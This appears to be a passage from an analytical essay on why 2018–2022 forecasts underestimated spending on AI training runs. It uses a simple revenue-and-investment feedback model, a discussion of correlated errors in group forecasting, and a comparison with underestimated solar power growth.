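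**Strategic building.** Microsoft's investment and supercomputer were public by 2020, and one XPT team mentioned competition between companies with "deep pockets". A forecaster didn't need to know about ChatGPT to see that companies had an incentive to build before their rivals. But the strength of that incentive depends on how much demand the companies expect, and in 2022 their capex had been growing slowly for several years. A forecaster could have foreseen that competition would raise investment and still have predicted far less than $700 billion a year.

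Cotra had allowed for borrowing against market value, so the error of leaving it out was clearly avoidable. That omission explains almost none of the error for 2024, though, because Microsoft had enough cash to pay for a $390 million training run many times over. Borrowing matters much more for total spending in 2026, but some of its forms were hard to imagine in 2022, when Anthropic had no public product. Epoch AI reports that by 2026 investors were willing to lend $4.5 billion for Anthropic's chips without Broadcom's support.

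Carey knew that AlphaGo Zero's hardware also served other projects, and OpenAI had pointed out that inference took most neural-network compute. Both facts were public and relevant to estimating a ceiling on AI compute, but none of the forecasts discussed here combined them, so it would be too harsh to call the omission obvious.

### Two paths from the same starting point

None of the low forecasts modelled how this year's sales affect next year's budget. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls this the "economic feedback loop", in which better AI brings in revenue or investment that pays for more data, computers and researchers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* likewise finds that growth in compute "both relied on and enabled" the industry's growing economic importance.

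A small model shows how much the loop matters. Suppose a developer's backers give it $300 million a year whatever happens. It also spends whatever it earned the year before, and other investors add $1.50 for every dollar of revenue they expect next year:

next year's budget = $300 million + this year's revenue + 1.5 × revenue expected next year

In both versions, with and without a successful product, the developer starts with a budget of $400 million. Without the product, it earns 10 cents for every dollar it spends, and investors expect no growth. With it, the developer earns 40 cents per dollar, and investors expect revenue to triple.

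| Year | Budget without the product | Revenue | Budget with the product | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $400 million | $40 million | $400 million | $160 million |
| 2 | $400 million | $40 million | $1.2 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 3 | $400 million | $40 million | $2.9 billion | $1.2 billion |
| 4 | $400 million | $40 million | $6.7 billion | $2.7 billion |
| 5 | $400 million | $40 million | $15.0 billion | $6.0 billion |

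Final training runs took roughly 7 percent of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. If the largest training run takes the same share of the budget here, it costs $28 million in year 5 without the product and about $1 billion with it. By coincidence, these figures are close to the superforecasters' $35 million for 2024 and Cotra's $1 billion for 2025. Both forecasts could describe the same developer, depending on whether its product sells.

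The 40 cents is realistic. OpenAI's revenue covered 38 percent of its costs in 2025, and Anthropic's covered at most 36 percent. Epoch AI cites an "optimistic" Anthropic projection of $4.5 billion in revenue and implied expenses of $9.7 billion, which would have put the share at 46 percent. The $1.50 is invented and may be low. In 2025, OpenAI expected to earn $12.7 billion and spent $34 billion, about $30 billion more than its 2024 revenue. That $30 billion is about $2.40 for each dollar of expected revenue.

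In the model, each dollar of this year's budget adds this much to next year's:

revenue per dollar × (1 + 1.5 × expected growth in revenue)

With the product, each dollar of spending brings in 0.4 × (1 + 1.5 × 3), or $2.20, for the next year's budget, so the budget more than doubles every year. Without it, the figure is 25 cents and the budget levels off. Spending stalls when the figure is below $1. If investors expect revenue to triple, the developer needs to earn only about 18 cents per dollar of spending to reach $1, and a small difference in sales near that point can decide whether spending stalls or keeps growing.

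Investors can also stop the growth by themselves. Suppose that in year 5 they stop expecting revenue to rise, although customers still pay 40 cents for every dollar spent. Each dollar of budget then adds exactly $1 to the next year's, and the budget grows only 2 percent in year 6.

The model leaves out chip shortages and the waste from expanding too fast. *GATE* (2025), a much larger model of AI and the economy, includes a penalty for fast expansion. In one of its examples, a year's investment equal to the existing stock of computers loses about 70 percent of its value to adjustment costs. Penalties like that would slow the successful path considerably, but the two paths would still separate.

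Nobody in 2022 could have estimated these numbers well. Even in 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that revenue figures appear infrequently and that outside investment still pays for most of the developers' spending. But forecasters didn't need the numbers to see that there were two paths. Carey had mentioned economic returns in 2018, and in August 2022 Cotra had suggested making investment respond to lucrative uses, so leaving the idea out was at least partly avoidable.

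### A low median and a narrow range

If a successful product seems unlikely, the median forecast should stay near the flat path, but the top of the range should be well above it. The typical superforecaster's 90 percent range for 2024 ended at $70 million, which left only a 5 percent chance of exceeding that sum for any reason.

If a forecaster with this range had instead given a 10 percent chance to a product that would push the largest run above $200 million, the top of the range would have had to be above $200 million too. The median would have risen only from $35 million to about $37 million. The forecaster could have made this change without predicting ChatGPT or thinking that anything like it was likely.

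Cotra's model had a related weakness. She got willingness to spend roughly right but was too sure about algorithms. Astral Codex Ten quotes a criticism by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that the model was overconfident because it gave important inputs single values instead of ranges. It put less than a 10 percent chance on transformative AI arriving as soon as many forecasters now expect.

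### Ceilings, plateaus and shared mistakes

Carey's upper bound of $200 billion is consistent with a largest training run of $10 million, $1 billion or $100 billion, so it is almost no help in judging which is likely. Garfinkel used Carey's analysis appropriately, as a reason to doubt that the very fast trend could last. The XPT team that used the analysis to support a forecast of flat spending made an avoidable error, because the post the team cited described its figures as upper bounds.

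The apparent plateau was based on very little data. The forum post *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* found a slowdown between 2018 and 2021. This was strong evidence that the old trend had ended, but it couldn't show that compute had stopped growing.

By the time the tournament began in June 2022, compute was clearly growing again. In April, Google had published PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens. Training it took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP by Kaplan and colleagues' rule, eight times as much as GPT-3. Newer chips kept the cost from rising as fast, but one XPT team still put the cost of the largest runs at about $10 million, about twice another team's figure of $4.6 million for GPT-3. If costs had risen from the lower figure to the higher one between 2020 and 2022 and kept growing at that rate, they would have passed $200 million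 by the end of 2030, about double the superforecasters' median.

The group discussions may have made such mistakes harder to correct. Averaging many forecasts works well when people make different mistakes. If 32 people make independent errors of similar size, the typical error of their average is about 18 percent of one person's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the figure is about 72 percent, and adding more people barely reduces it.

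On a related XPT question about the price of computing, forecasters shared an error that discussion did not correct. According to the team rationales that Hadshar quotes, many relied on an outdated Wikipedia article linked in the question, and so predicted future prices higher than those already achieved. One team found that five of its eight members had used faulty data and concluded that its forecast was faulty, but did not correct it.

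Discussion often gives forecasters information they lacked, so it would be wrong to blame it in general. But a reader who sees only the final median can't tell how much the forecasters disagreed before the discussion. Organisers can show this by reporting the initial forecasts alongside the final ones, as the XPT report did.

### In defence of the forecasters

The main results of Carey and of Lohn and Musser were conditional. Carey said the trend would have to end within five or six years "given a broadly similar economic situation to the present one". Lohn and Musser worked out what would happen if the 3.4-month doubling continued. Nothing that happened after ChatGPT refutes either calculation.

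Policy advice also had to rest on what people knew at the time. When Lohn and Musser wrote in January 2022, a chip shortage had pushed some GPUs to two or three times their retail price and was delaying cars, phones and games consoles. They warned that computing might get more expensive as demand outran supply. An adviser who told the government to expect hundreds of billions of dollars of private AI investment would have had very little evidence.

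ChatGPT might also have failed. OpenAI had probably finished training GPT-4 before ChatGPT's release, at an amortised cost of $40 million, so the superforecasters' median of $35 million for 2024 would still have been slightly low. But if investors had then lost interest and GPT-4 had remained the largest training run, the median would have looked very accurate, and Cotra's forecast of $1 billion for 2025 would have been 25 times too high. Critics might now fault her for ignoring the downturn and the flat years before it.

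This is a good defence of the low medians for 2024. It doesn't excuse the narrow ranges, because a forecaster who thinks a surge is unlikely can still say how unlikely. It also doesn't fully excuse advice that depended on spending staying low. A government that saw a 10 percent chance of a surge would have had good reason to prepare for one, just as it prepares for floods that probably won't happen this year.

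### The solar comparison

Experts had underestimated a fast-growing technology before. In 2009 the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar power capacity, and the International Energy Agency, which advises governments, projected 244 gigawatts by 2030. The world passed that level in 2016 and had about 1,400 gigawatts by the end of 2023.

The IEA's projection implied growth of about 12 percent a year, but capacity grew by about 34 percent a year between 2009 and 2023. As with AI spending, a higher forecast was available at the time. The campaign group Greenpeace projected 921 gigawatts by 2030, which was also too low but much closer.

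Both sets of forecasts predicted that fast growth would slow sharply without a strong explanation of what would slow it, and gave too little weight to a feedback loop. Solar panels get roughly a fifth cheaper each time total production doubles, and the lower prices attract more buyers, whose orders increase production again.

But the solar loop works through falling prices, and manufacturers can still make panels cheaply when investors become nervous. The AI loop works through rising budgets, and a developer that depends on new investment may then have to cut its spending within a year. Past solar growth is therefore poor evidence that AI spending will keep growing.

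The IEA's error is also harder to excuse in one respect, because its new projections each year kept underestimating solar through much of the following decade, even as each year's figures showed the mistake. The XPT participants made one set of forecasts, and the most important evidence arrived a month after they finished. But the IEA's main projections largely assumed that governments would stick to existing or announced policies, so they were partly conditional, like Carey's.

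Solar power is a famous example because the forecasts were so low, and choosing famous underestimates makes experts look more consistently cautious than they are. The XPT superforecasters' forecast for carbon capture in 2024 was about 30 times too high. Raising every expert forecast of a new technology would have improved their forecasts of AI spending but made their carbon capture forecast worse.
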